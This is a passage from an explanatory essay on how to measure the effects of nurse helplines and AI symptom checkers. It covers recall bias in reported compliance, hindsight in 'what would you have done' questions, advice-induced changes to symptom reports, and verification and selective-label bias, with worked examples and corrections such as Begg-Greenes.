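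However, compliance varies so much between services that the variation can easily hide the effect of how researchers measured it. A review by Blank and colleagues found rates from 56% to 98%, with a median of 77%, while one by Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher put overall compliance at 62%. Lake and colleagues warn that both reviews include some self-reported data.

Scoring the same callers in two ways is more informative. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite a survey of patients who had spoken to a GP through healthdirect, the Australian helpline. Of these patients, 94.0% said they had followed the advice, but what they said they did matched the GP's written record of the advice for 86.8%. The gap of about 7 percentage points most likely arises because some patients remembered different advice from what the GP recorded. Lying about behaviour can't explain it, because both figures rely on patients' own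 accounts of what they did.

In *Medical telephone triage and subsequent patient behaviour*, Niemann, Meer and colleagues interviewed 748 people about a week or more after their 2001 calls to Medi-24, Switzerland's first medical call centre. They asked what the nurse had advised and what the caller had done. Of callers told to look after themselves, 78% remembered the advice correctly, compared with 68% of those told to get emergency care and 62% of those told to see a GP within a week. Of the callers told to get emergency care, 21% remembered being told to see a GP.

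Remembering advice as less urgent than it was is a worrying error for someone with chest discomfort. If they were told to go to hospital that night but remember "see your doctor this week" and do that, they will sincerely report that they followed the advice.

Niemann and colleagues compared callers' accounts of what they did with the recorded advice and found 56% compliance. They also asked callers who had not complied for their reasons. Of the 176 whose reasons they list, 30% believed they had complied. Counting those callers as compliant would raise the rate to 63%, or to 69% if the same share of all non-compliers believed this. Asking these callers "did you follow the advice?" might therefore have inflated the result by 7 to 13 points, even if everyone answered honestly.

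None of this shows how often people misstate what they did. Measuring that would require checking each person's account against their records. There is even less evidence on symptom checkers. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a 2019 systematic review, found only two studies that reported whether people followed the advice or intended to. One asked 192 users of a Dutch triage website whether they meant to follow its advice. Only 35 answered a later survey about what they had done, and 20 of them said they had followed it.

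### Checking callers' memories against recordings

Hansen and Hunskaar (2011), in *Understanding of and adherence to advice after telephone counselling by nurse*, used call recordings from an out-of-hours clinic in Norway. Unlike a log, which contains only what the nurse chose to write down, the recordings contain what the caller heard. They interviewed 100 people whom a nurse had advised by phone without referring them to a doctor, on average nine days after the call.

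The clinic's head nurse listened to each recording and answered six questions about it, such as whether the nurse on the call had said what symptoms to look out for. A researcher then asked the caller the same questions without knowing the head nurse's answers. Of the 100 callers, 99 said they had understood the advice and 93 said they had followed it. Hansen and Hunskaar report that callers' answers agreed with the recordings 82.6% of the time, though the six figures in their table average 80.7%.

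Agreement of about 80% sounds good, but some of it would occur by chance. If the head nurse and the caller each answered "yes" to 80% of questions at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 for a shared "yes", plus 0.2 × 0.2 for a shared "no"). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two of the Norwegian questions show why the correction matters, since observed agreement was 82% on both. One was whether the nurse had given understandable medical advice. Nearly everyone said yes, so chance agreement, worked back from the published figures, was about 70.5%:

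(0.82 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.39

The other was whether the nurse had said if or when to contact a GP. Here the answers were more evenly divided and chance agreement was only about 51%:

(0.82 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.63

So callers were considerably better at remembering whether the nurse had mentioned a GP than the raw percentages suggest. On the other three questions for which Hansen and Hunskaar could calculate kappa, it was lower:

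| Question | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the nurse say what to look out for? | 73% | 0.38 |
| Did the nurse say the caller could ring back? | 77% | 0.42 |
| Did the nurse explain why the patient could wait? | 76% | 0.32 |

There is no kappa for the sixth question, whether the caller had enough time to explain the problem, because the head nurse answered "yes" for all 100 calls, which left no variation to measure agreement against.

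Even these values may be too high. When one side answered "yes" or "no" and the other answered "not relevant", Hansen and Hunskaar changed "not relevant" to match the other answer, which turned a disagreement into an agreement. The head nurse was also judging calls taken at her own clinic, which may have biased her answers.

On these three questions, callers tended to give the nurses too much credit. The head nurse found an offer to ring back if necessary in 63 recordings, but 79 callers remembered one. The head nurse also found clear information on what to look out for in 60 recordings, while 68 callers reported receiving it. A clinic that relied on the interviews would overestimate how often its nurses gave these safety warnings.

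The researchers didn't check the 93% compliance figure against any record of what callers did. Reported compliance varied with trust. All 74 callers who said they trusted the nurse also said they had followed the advice, compared with 19 of the 26 who said they trusted the nurse only partly or not at all.

Trust may well make people follow advice, but callers answered the questions about trust and about following the advice in the same interview, days after finding out how things went. Someone whose fever had passed might remember the nurse more warmly, and someone who wanted to be agreeable might say yes to both questions. Hansen and Hunskaar recognised that callers may have wanted to please. They told each caller that the interviewer had no connection with the clinic, but it was the head nurse who had phoned to recruit them.

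Hansen and Hunskaar also ask whether nurses have a potentially dangerous authority, since even callers who weren't confident in the advice mostly said they followed it. That concern is reasonable if the reports are true, but if politeness led some callers to overstate how closely they followed the advice, the nurses may have had less influence than the interviews suggest.

### What would you have done without the call?

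Helplines often ask callers what they would have done if the service had not existed, to get Y₀, the outcome without the advice, directly from them. The answer is always hypothetical, but if callers give it after receiving the advice, the advice may also influence it.

Before assessing callers, nurses at Medi-24 asked them what care they would otherwise have sought. Niemann and colleagues chose this order so that the nurse's advice could not bias the answer. Of the callers, 19% said they would have sought emergency care, and 29% later reported having done so. The increase may partly reflect people who became sicker in the meantime.

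healthdirect also asks during the call. McKenzie, Dunt and Yates, in *Patient intention and self-reported compliance in relation to emergency department attendance*, studied 2,783 people whom a healthdirect nurse had passed on to a GP by phone. The nurse asked, "What would you have done today/this evening if you hadn't called the helpline?" This came before the GP's advice, although callers may already have heard something from the nurse. In a survey within the following month, callers said what they had actually done.

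Of the 934 who had planned to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance, 559 reported doing something less urgent. But 458 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one, so the total fell from 934 to 833, a net reduction of 101 visits, or 11%. Anyone who followed up only the callers with emergency plans would have found a 60% reduction, more than five times the net figure, even if they had asked the question at the right time.

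Li, Lake and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related calls received by a national telenursing triage and advice service*, found 1,277 calls about medicines in which the caller had intended to go to an emergency department or ring for an ambulance. The nurses advised none of these callers to do so, and Li and colleagues suggest that the service may have prevented some unnecessary visits. They acknowledge that they don't know whether callers took the advice.

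For *Impact of a telephone triage service for non-critical emergencies in Switzerland* (Thierrin, Augsburger and colleagues, 2021), students phoned people two to four weeks after they had called a nurse line in the canton of Vaud. Of the 412 people in the analysis, 242 said they would have gone to an emergency department or walk-in clinic without the line, and 174 said they had gone to one. Thierrin and colleagues calculated a 28.1% reduction in these visits and, applying it to the line's 200,000 annual calls, estimated that the service could prevent around 30,000 emergency consultations a year.

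Everything in that calculation depends on callers' memories, apparently including the advice, since the researchers describe taking the date and time of the call and the caller's place of residence from the service's database, but not the advice. People who have forgotten what the nurse said may work it out from what they did, which could help to explain why advice and behaviour matched so well, with a kappa of 0.79 for going to an emergency department. On the scale Thierrin and colleagues use, that is "substantial" agreement, while most of the Norwegian kappas, which compared memories with recordings, would be only "fair".

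### How hindsight could create savings

Suppose 100 people call a helpline, and 30 of them would otherwise have gone to an emergency department. The nurses persuade 20 of the 30 to stay away, but also send 15 others who would have stayed home. There are now 25 visits instead of 30.

Weeks later, an interviewer asks all 100 callers what they would have done without the line. The 15 whom the nurses sent to hospital have since learned that their symptoms warranted the visit, and ten of them now say they would have gone anyway. That makes 40 people who say they would have gone, compared with 25 who did, so the line appears to have reduced hospital visits by 15 instead of 5, although the same people went.

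Callers who stayed home could add to the error. They may remember how frightened they were when they called, or feel grateful to the nurse, and say they would have gone to hospital. But someone whose pain disappeared an hour after the call may decide that they would never have gone, which would make the saving look too small. It isn't obvious in advance which error would be larger.

The three Australian and Swiss studies fit the idea that hindsight inflates savings. Medi-24, which asked callers about their plans before advising them, had more emergency care than planned. The healthdirect study had slightly less, and the Vaud study, which asked afterwards, had much less. This is weak evidence because the services differ in other ways. Medi-24 served customers of health insurers and patients of GP cooperatives, while the Vaud line is for non-critical emergencies, so its callers may have been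 much more likely to be considering a hospital visit already.

NHS England also asks people afterwards what they would have done without NHS 111. The purpose, according to its *20210507 NHS111PS experience survey specification* (2021), is to assess the impact of NHS 111 on other urgent and emergency services. In the survey for October 2020 to March 2021, 19% of respondents said they would have contacted the ambulance service, and 22% said an emergency department. Four years later, the shares were 12% and 21%, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note Patient Experience Survey Oct 2024 to Mar 2025* (2025).

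These percentages don't measure savings, because they don't subtract the people whom NHS 111 sent to those services. Subtracting them can reverse the conclusion. According to O'Cathain and colleagues, the wider evaluation of the four pilot areas found that NHS 111 had increased emergency ambulance use.

Thierrin and colleagues mention recall bias as a possible limitation but don't estimate its size. None of the other studies here measured the hindsight effect either, because none asked the same callers the question both before the advice and weeks later. In Vaud, the entire estimated saving would disappear if just 68 of the 412 people interviewed, about one in six, were wrong to say that they would have gone to an emergency department.

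## Does advice or a suggested diagnosis change the symptoms people report?

Callers to nurse lines often misremember what the nurse told them. Advice may also change how people describe the illness itself. Someone with a tight chest who has read about indigestion may report "heartburn" the next day. If an AI assistant had instead suggested a possible heart attack, the same person might have described a crushing pain and remembered that their left arm had felt odd.

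Patients give unreliable histories even without AI advice. They misunderstand questions, forget things, judge their symptoms against those of people they know, and leave out what embarrasses them. Many of these errors go in different directions, so they partly cancel out in a large sample. Errors caused by advice would tend to shift reports toward what the advice suggested, so collecting more reports would not remove them.

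Advice could change a symptom report by at least four routes:

| Route | What the advice changes | In the chest pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Which sensations the person notices | After reading about arm pain, the person notices an ache they would have ignored |
| Reinterpretation and memory | What a sensation means, and what the person recalls about it | The tightness becomes "heartburn", and a heavy dinner comes to mind |
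| Borrowed wording | The terms the person uses | "It feels tight" becomes "radiating chest pressure" |
| Deliberate emphasis | What the person chooses to stress | The person calls the pain severe so that someone will see them tonight |

Attention is the hardest of these routes to classify, because dwelling on a pain may make it hurt more, which would be a state effect. The other routes are reporting effects.

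### Being told that something is wrong

In 1988 the psychologists Robert Croyle and Gordon Sande told some students that a test had found an enzyme deficiency. The deficiency was fictitious, but these students recalled more of its supposed symptoms. The diagnosis can't have changed how they had felt before, so it must have changed what they remembered or chose to mention. A year later, Baumann and colleagues gave people false blood pressure readings. Those who believed their pressure was high reported more of the symptoms people commonly associate with high blood pressure, although it usually causes none.

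Experiments on sleep come closer to what consumer devices do now. In *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, Semler and Harvey (2005) told 22 people with insomnia, when they woke on three consecutive mornings, that they had slept well or badly. Movement sensors showed no difference in their sleep between the two kinds of feedback, but people had more negative thoughts on days when they were told they had slept badly. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) describes a larger experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned 63 people with insomnia to receive falsely good or falsely bad sleep scores. The scores biased the daytime symptoms that people reported.

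False feedback in the morning can't change how someone slept the night before. But someone who is told they slept badly may feel more tired by lunchtime, so these experiments probably capture changes in both how tired people are and how they report it. A developer who checked the sleep score against reported tiredness would find that the two agreed, partly because the score had caused the tiredness.

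Suggestion doesn't always change the symptoms people report. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* tested whether precautionary information would make people report more symptoms during exposure to a sham field. It found no overall effect on symptoms, but participants who felt more anxious blamed more of their symptoms on the sham field.

*The Effects of Health Anxiety and Litigation Potential on Symptom Endorsement* also linked health anxiety to reported side effects, in an experiment built around an announcement that the US Food and Drug Administration was recalling some medicines. How often people said they had used the medicines accounted for 3.6% of the variation in the side effects they reported, and a measure of health anxiety accounted for another 21.7%. This is a correlation, and anxious people may report more symptoms whatever they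 have just heard. Still, it suggests that an average over all users could hide a much larger effect among worried users, who may also be the most likely to consult a symptom checker.

### False summaries of people's own symptoms

An AI assistant often repeats a user's symptoms back before offering an explanation. In *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011) studied what happens when people hear a wrong summary of their own symptoms. They asked 78 students to rate their psychological symptoms, then falsely told them that they had rated two of the symptoms relatively highly. In an interview about the scores, 63% of the students did not notice the change. When those students rated themselves again a week later, their ratings of the two symptoms had moved towards the false scores.

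Some of them may just have been going along with the interviewer. The experiment in *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* reduced that pressure by giving feedback through a computer. Eighty people filled in a symptom checklist, and a program then showed them a bogus analysis of their answers. It reported four of each person's ratings correctly and inflated two others by two points. Forty-nine people, or 66% of those counted, accepted both inflated scores, and 35 of the 49 made up explanations for symptoms they had never rated so highly. When they filled in the checklist again, their ratings of the two inflated symptoms rose sharply, while their ratings of the other four rose moderately.

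People chose whether to accept the false scores, so those who did may be more suggestible than those who didn't. Comparing inflated and uninflated symptoms within the same person gives much stronger evidence, because the researchers chose at random which ratings to inflate. This experiment is the closest laboratory parallel to AI feedback, although the program altered people's ratings, which a developer would regard as a bug.

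The direction of the error also matters. In *Symptom Self-Reports Are Susceptible to Misinformation* (2017), Merckelbach, Dalsklev and colleagues altered the symptom ratings of 60 students, raising one rating and lowering another for each student. About 82% accepted the raised score and 67% the lowered one. When 55 of the students returned some days later, they tended to rate the first symptom higher than before, but the evidence that they rated the second lower was less clear. The app in the original chest pain example reassures the user, so it pushes reports downward, the direction with weaker evidence. An assistant that suggests a frightening diagnosis may well distort later reports more than one that recommends rest.

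In a second experiment, the same researchers used a subtler suggestion. They falsely told 50 students that a slight majority of their peers regularly experienced certain symptoms. When the students completed the checklist again, their ratings of other symptoms had fallen, but their ratings of the supposedly common ones had not. Without the other symptoms for comparison, the false information would have seemed to have no effect. An app that asked the same questions twice could also record such a fall as recovery.

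Memories of events can also change over much longer periods. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, researchers gave soldiers false information about an event during their deployment. Of the 213 who at first said they had not experienced it, 55 (26%) said seven months later that they had. Studies of AI and eyewitness memory raise a similar concern.

Language models can produce false summaries without their developers intending it. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, give the example of a patient who writes "I think this is anxiety", which a summary could turn into "symptoms caused by anxiety". They recommend letting patients correct the summary before a clinician sees it, but caution that a patient's approval doesn't make every detail correct. Most students in Merckelbach's study missed a change to their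 own ratings, so many patients will probably approve a fluent summary with a mistake in it, and some may then repeat the mistake to the doctor as their own recollection.

### Reading about other people's symptoms

Even accurate information from an assistant about a condition can change how people describe themselves. In *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 104 American adults with no diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to read five posts on a simulated social media site. One group read factual posts about living with ADHD, another read posts that exaggerated how common and severe it is, and a control group read about unrelated conditions such as acid reflux. Everyone then answered 18 screening questions about their attention and restlessness.

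On a scale from 0 to 36, the average inattention score was 13.4 in the control group, 15.8 after the exaggerated posts and 18.3 after the factual ones. The difference between the factual and control groups was statistically significant. For the same comparison on hyperactivity, Zhang and colleagues report a borderline p-value of 0.05 in their text but a clearly non-significant 0.47 in their table, so the inattention result is more reliable.

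Zhang and colleagues conclude that factual posts distort self-assessment more than exaggerated ones, but the scores of people who read factual posts and people who read exaggerated ones did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish this. Their explanation is plausible, since many readers of the exaggerated posts found them sensational or couldn't recognise themselves in them. The experiment does suggest that sober, accurate information can change symptom reports, so correcting an assistant's factual errors wouldn't necessarily prevent the distortion.

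Participants' comments suggest that the posts affected their answers in more than one way. One said the posts were "quite fresh on my mind" and so thought harder about past lapses of attention, which fits an explanation based on attention and memory. Another recognised symptoms from the posts in the questionnaire and "made sure to mark those higher". This person may have remembered real difficulties, but consciously chose to emphasise them.

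Writing about an illness may have a similar effect. In *Writing about chronic fatigue increases somatic complaints*, Jelicic, Frederix and Merckelbach asked participants to imagine that they or a friend had chronic fatigue syndrome and to make up a story about how it affected daily life. These participants later reported more bodily complaints than people who had written about their choice of studies. Someone who describes a feared illness to a chatbot is doing something comparable, though the participants received no advice.

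Zhang and colleagues call the higher ADHD scores an overestimate. This is hard to prove because they had no independent measure of inattention. Random assignment shows that the posts changed people's answers, but some readers may have recognised a real problem that the control group overlooked.

### Textbook wording and deliberate emphasis

The evidence on borrowed wording is thinner, and the best-known kind of case is a doctor's anecdote. *Navigating clinical care when patients consult ChatGPT first* (Ben. K) retells one from an ophthalmologist. A patient complained of "a curtain cutting across their visual field", a classic description of a detached retina, but the examination found something benign. The patient then admitted that the real symptoms were milder, passing disturbances of vision. ChatGPT had suggested a detached retina, and the patient feared the doctor would miss it unless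 the symptoms were described in the right words.

This is a second-hand anecdote, so we can't infer from it how common such behaviour is. It does show that a patient can combine borrowed wording with deliberate emphasis, and can exaggerate without an improper motive. This patient believed the diagnosis and was trying to help the doctor find it.

Chatbots sometimes encourage people to prepare for an appointment as if the doctor might not listen. In Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, a 64-year-old woman describes asking Microsoft's Copilot about the results of a heart stress test. Her doctor later confirmed Copilot's reading. Copilot also offered to help write questions for her appointment, to make sure the doctors "don't gloss over anything". A patient who expects to be brushed off has a reason to make the symptoms sound worse.

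Deliberate exaggeration can turn into sincere belief. In Scientific American's *Self-Fulfilling Fakery*, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus comments on an experiment in which Merckelbach and colleagues got students to falsely report symptoms. Loftus says people who have reported a symptom such as trouble concentrating, even if they would never have mentioned it unprompted, may later say they really have it. The patient with the "curtain" confessed after an examination found nothing wrong. Without that examination, the patient might have kept describing a curtain and eventually remembered seeing it.

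An emergency clinician describes a related case in *Your Patient Already Asked ChatGPT* (St Emlyn's). A patient with chest pain arrived convinced that it was a heart attack because ChatGPT had said so. The heart tracing was inconclusive, the blood test for heart damage was negative, and the clinician judged that the pain did not come from the heart. The patient still wanted to know why ChatGPT had been so certain. In a developer's follow-up survey, this patient might report that the hospital had missed a heart attack.

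A clinician who knows a patient has used a chatbot can ask for the symptoms again in the patient's own words, but patients may not mention it. One Australian GP told InSight+ (2026) that only one patient had ever brought up using AI without being asked, though people were open about it when asked. But Chen and colleagues report that in the Sichuan hospital trial, 80.6% of the chatbot users who answered the patient survey said they had told their doctor. Few patients answered the survey, and the hospital itself had given them the chatbot link, which may have made it easier to mention.

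### Writing for a chatbot or for a doctor

People also describe symptoms differently depending on who they think will read about them. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) summarises an experiment by Moritz Reis and colleagues, published in *Nature Health*. They asked 500 people to write simulated reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging how urgently the writer needed care, and were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for the doctor. The researchers found the same drop in usefulness among participants who actually had the symptoms at the time.

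A difference of 27 characters is only a few words, but that is enough to report that pain is "spreading to my left arm." The researchers suggest that people doubt a machine can understand what is particular about their case, and that some distrust its diagnoses or worry about privacy.

This effect comes from the audience, not from advice, because participants wrote their reports before any advice could influence them. Someone measuring the influence of advice could confuse the two. Suppose a developer compares what patients typed into a chatbot with what they told a doctor the next day, and finds extra symptoms in the second report. The chatbot's answer may have suggested those symptoms, or the patients might have told the doctor more anyway because the doctor is a person.

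### Could advice make symptom reports more accurate?

Many patients leave out symptoms that matter, so a longer list after using an assistant may be a better list. Sorin and Klang note that someone who says "dizzy" may mean the room is spinning, they feel unsteady, or they are about to faint. Another patient may blame a medicine without saying what it did. They cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient and the doctor described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of cases. Patients named a median of two symptoms and doctors named one, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whose account was better.

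Sorin and Klang describe an analysis of 302 consultations in which patients gave longer descriptions and mentioned more distinct symptoms when the opening question was general than when they were asked to confirm a problem already named. An assistant that begins with an open question might therefore get more detail from patients than a hurried doctor does, while one that starts with a likely diagnosis might get less.

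Some evidence from patients is encouraging. In a study of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, 100 people had a supervised text conversation with it before seeing their usual doctor. In interviews afterwards, patients said it had helped them organise what they wanted to discuss, and clinicians said that patients arrived better prepared. In two of the 114 conversations that patients started, a concern about pregnancy or mental health emerged that differed from the complaint in the chart. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* covers 410 emergency patients with chest pain. The researchers compared the histories that doctors entered in the records with those that a computer program collected during the same visit, and concluded that the program improved the data.

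Those studies mostly concern questions rather than conclusions. "Does the pain spread anywhere?" leaves the answer open, but a person who has been told "this could be a heart attack" knows which answer would fit. Questions can still suggest symptoms, but a developer can design them to counter bias. In a second experiment with 100 people, Zhang and colleagues tested three chatbot symptom checkers, two of which prompted users to reflect on the evidence for their answers or to think through alternatives. They report that these prompts reduced the bias from the social media posts.

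Prompting can lead more people to report a symptom they have, but also more people to report one they don't have. In an invented example, ten of 100 people with chest discomfort have pain that spreads to the arm. Before using an assistant, five of those ten mention it, and two of the other 90 mistakenly do too. After reading that arm pain can signal a heart attack, nine of the ten mention it, but so do 18 of the other 90.

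| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who report arm pain | 7 | 27 |
| Sensitivity | 50% (5 of 10) | 90% (9 of 10) |
| Specificity | 98% (88 of 90) | 80% (72 of 90) |
| Share of reports that are correct | 71% (5 of 7) | 33% (9 of 27) |

The second column may be better for an emergency nurse, since missing a heart attack is worse than examining some healthy people, but it is much worse for a developer who wants to know how common arm pain is among users. The developer also sees only the top row, and so can't tell whether a rise from 7 to 27 means the assistant has uncovered symptoms or created them.

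### What patients then tell a doctor

No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to receive advice from a chatbot or symptom checker and then checked the symptoms they described to a clinician against an independent measure. The claim that such advice changes the symptoms people report is therefore an inference from laboratory experiments, most of which involved students, mild symptoms or deliberately false feedback.

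Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this. After their month-long trial, they asked doctors how clearly patients had described their symptoms. Among doctors whose patients could be offered the chatbot, 24.8% answered "very clearly", compared with 19.4% of doctors whose patients were never offered it. The doctors didn't know about the experiment, so a wish to praise or criticise the chatbot can't explain the gap.

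However, the percentages come from small numbers of doctors, 27 of 109 in the first group and 12 of 62 in the second. If three more doctors in the second group had given the top answer, the gap would almost have disappeared. Also, fewer than one in ten of the patients the first group was describing had used the chatbot, because only some were offered it and most of those ignored it. Chen and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

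A clear description can also be inaccurate. "A curtain cutting across my visual field" is very clear, and an ophthalmologist filling in this survey before the eye examination might have given the top mark to a patient who said this.

Another Chinese trial, which Sorin and Klang review, randomised 2,138 people to test PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Patients and companions who used it without help from staff rated ease of communication with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among those who did not use it. Communication may have improved because patients explained themselves better, or because the specialist had read PreA's report before the appointment and already knew what they were going to say. The report also included suggested diagnoses and tests. Sorin and Klang conclude that studies have not yet shown whether AI helps clinicians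 establish the main complaint more accurately.

If advice changes what patients tell doctors, it can also bias the diagnoses later used to judge that advice, because a doctor's diagnosis often depends largely on the patient's account. Suppose an assistant suggests migraine, the patient describes the headache in the assistant's terms, and the doctor writes "migraine" in the chart. A developer who compares the suggestion with the chart will count the suggestion as correct, even though it influenced the account the doctor relied on.

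Breda and colleagues tested Google's symptom assistant against diagnoses that users reported, and asked clinicians to rate how appropriate those diagnoses were. That can catch an implausible diagnosis, but clinicians who rely on a patient's description can't tell whether the assistant changed it. The risk is smaller when a physical test can establish the diagnosis. The ophthalmologist could look at the retina, and a blood test can detect heart damage however the patient describes the symptoms. For headaches, insomnia or ADHD, a doctor has to rely much more on what the patient says.

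## Whose outcomes never reach the record?

When an app wrongly tells people to stay home, most of them never have the blood test that would reveal the mistake. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the reference test, and researchers calculate accuracy only from the people who got it.

The problem is much older than symptom checkers. Doctors usually send patients with an abnormal exercise stress test for angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, and send most patients with a normal result home. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an old review in which 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease had verification bias.

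### Apparent and true accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people use a symptom checker and 100 of them are seriously ill. The tool flags 70 of the 100 for urgent care, along with 180 people who are not seriously ill, and tells everyone else to stay home. Its true sensitivity is 70% (70 of 100) and its true specificity is 80% (720 of 900). Because most flagged users go to hospital, the developer learns the outcomes of 90% of them, but only 20% of the others.

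| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged users | 70 | 180 |
| Flagged users with a known outcome | 63 | 162 |
| All unflagged users | 30 | 720 |
| Unflagged users with a known outcome | 6 | 144 |

The known outcomes alone give a sensitivity of 91% (63 of 69) and a specificity of 47% (144 of 306). The tool seems to miss 9% of serious cases, when it really misses 30%. It seems to raise a false alarm for more than half of the people who are not seriously ill, when it really does so for one in five. A developer who trusted these figures would probably make the tool less cautious, which would make it miss even more people who are seriously ill.

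*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in screening, where leaving out people without a reference test makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The size of the error varies. In the breast cancer data in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, correcting for missing reference tests lowered a needle test's sensitivity from 97% to 86% but hardly changed its specificity.

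### The Begg-Greenes correction

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a simple correction. It divides each count by the share of its group whose outcomes the researcher knows:

63 ÷ 0.9 = 70 and 162 ÷ 0.9 = 180 for flagged users

6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 and 144 ÷ 0.2 = 720 for unflagged users

The correction gives the right values for both sensitivity, 70 ÷ (70 + 30) = 70%, and specificity, 720 ÷ (720 + 180) = 80%.

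The correction works here because the users with known outcomes are typical of their group. Among flagged users, 28% of those whose outcomes the developer knows are seriously ill (63 of 225), the same share as in the whole flagged group (70 of 250). Among unflagged users, the share is 4% both for those with known outcomes and for the whole group. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the method assumes people with a given test result are chosen at random for the reference test.

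Even if that is true, the corrected sensitivity may depend on very few people. The six known missed cases in the example stand for 30, so each counts as five. If the developer had happened to learn of only three, the corrected sensitivity would be 82%, and with nine it would be 61%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found such methods inadequate for studies with few false negatives, meaning ill people whom the test missed.

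Day and colleagues' own data contain an extreme case. Their trial gave 403 men three screening tests for prostate cancer, and doctors advised a biopsy for anyone with a positive result. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, one had a biopsy because software had flagged a suspicious area on his scan, and the other 220 had none. The Begg-Greenes method would apply his result to those 220, counting all of them as having significant cancer if his biopsy found it and none of them if it did not.

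### When missed cases come back

With a symptom checker, chance rarely decides whose outcome the developer learns. Someone whose indigestion clears up has no reason to see a doctor, while someone whose heart attack gets worse may call an ambulance. Suppose half of the 30 missed cases return because they get worse, so the developer learns of 15 of them instead of six. The tool's true sensitivity is still 70%. The developer now knows the outcomes of 159 of the 750 unflagged users (15 seriously ill and 144 not), or 21.2%, and applies the same correction:

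15 ÷ 0.212 ≈ 71 missed cases

70 ÷ (70 + 71) ≈ 50% sensitivity

The 15 came to the developer's attention because they were ill, but the correction treats them as a typical sample of seriously ill people who stayed home, found at the same rate as everyone else. Without any correction, the estimate would have been 81% (63 of 78), closer to the truth.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Users who die at home or go to a hospital that doesn't share its records may be less likely than others to appear in the data. If, for such reasons, the developer learned of only three of the 30 missed cases, the corrected sensitivity would be 82%.

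De Groot and colleagues recommend estimating missing outcomes from everything researchers know about a patient, such as age, symptoms and other test results. This helps if the recorded information explains who comes back, but they point out that the data can't show whether it does. In the original example, the developer doesn't know the outcomes of 625 users. The tool's sensitivity would be 9% if all 600 unflagged users in this group and none of the 25 flagged users were seriously ill, and 94% if the reverse were true. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions or new data, such as outcomes from a random sample of the people told to stay home.

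Phoning people who stayed home is cheaper than examining them, but the two methods don't give the same answer. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray. Those who passed were supposed to get a phone call 7 to 10 days later and return only if their answers raised concern. The study combined the X-ray and phone results as if they were equally reliable. However, 181 patients who passed had an X-ray, against the protocol. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate what X-rays would have found in everyone, the estimated share of passing patients without a fracture fell below the desired 97%. Doctors may have ordered some of those X-rays because something worried them. If so, the new estimate is too pessimistic, for the same reason as the 50% above.

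People contacted at home also don't always answer, as the follow-up emails in ESSENCE, the Portuguese symptom checker study, showed.

### Storing unexamined people as healthy

A developer who needs a label for every user may record everyone without a known outcome as "not seriously ill". In the example, this mislabels 31 people: 7 whom the tool flagged and 24 whom it told to stay home.

| | Share who are seriously ill | Share stored as seriously ill |
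|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 28% | 25% |
| Unflagged users | 4% | 0.8% |

A model trained on these labels would predict that people like the unflagged users have a 0.8% risk of serious illness, a fifth of the true figure. The tool's apparent sensitivity is still 91%, but its apparent specificity rises from 47% to 80%, which happens to be the true value. The developer therefore no longer sees the one bad figure that might have prompted someone to check the data.

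Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that researchers often label untested patients as not having the condition when they build models to predict sepsis or infections caught in hospital. Researchers do this because a model trained only on tested patients may be useful only for similar patients. But the practice treats a doctor's decision not to test someone as evidence that the person was well. Chang and colleagues warn that the resulting model may underestimate the risk of patients whom doctors test too little, and so encourage doctors to keep undertesting them.

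Chang and colleagues show mathematically that if two groups have the same characteristics and risks, a model will rank patients equally well in both, even if doctors test one group less. Gaps can appear when the groups differ. Heart disease, for instance, may cause different symptoms in women and men, and Chang and colleagues cite evidence of bias in how doctors investigate heart disease in women. If an app tells women with less typical symptoms to rest, their heart attacks may never enter the data that could correct the app.

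### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers call the same difficulty the selective labels problem. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, who use the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that person, so nobody can check a prediction about someone who stayed in jail.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lending company that wanted to use past applications to compare software with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. It had no repayment records for the loans that officers had refused and the software would have approved, because those loans were never made.

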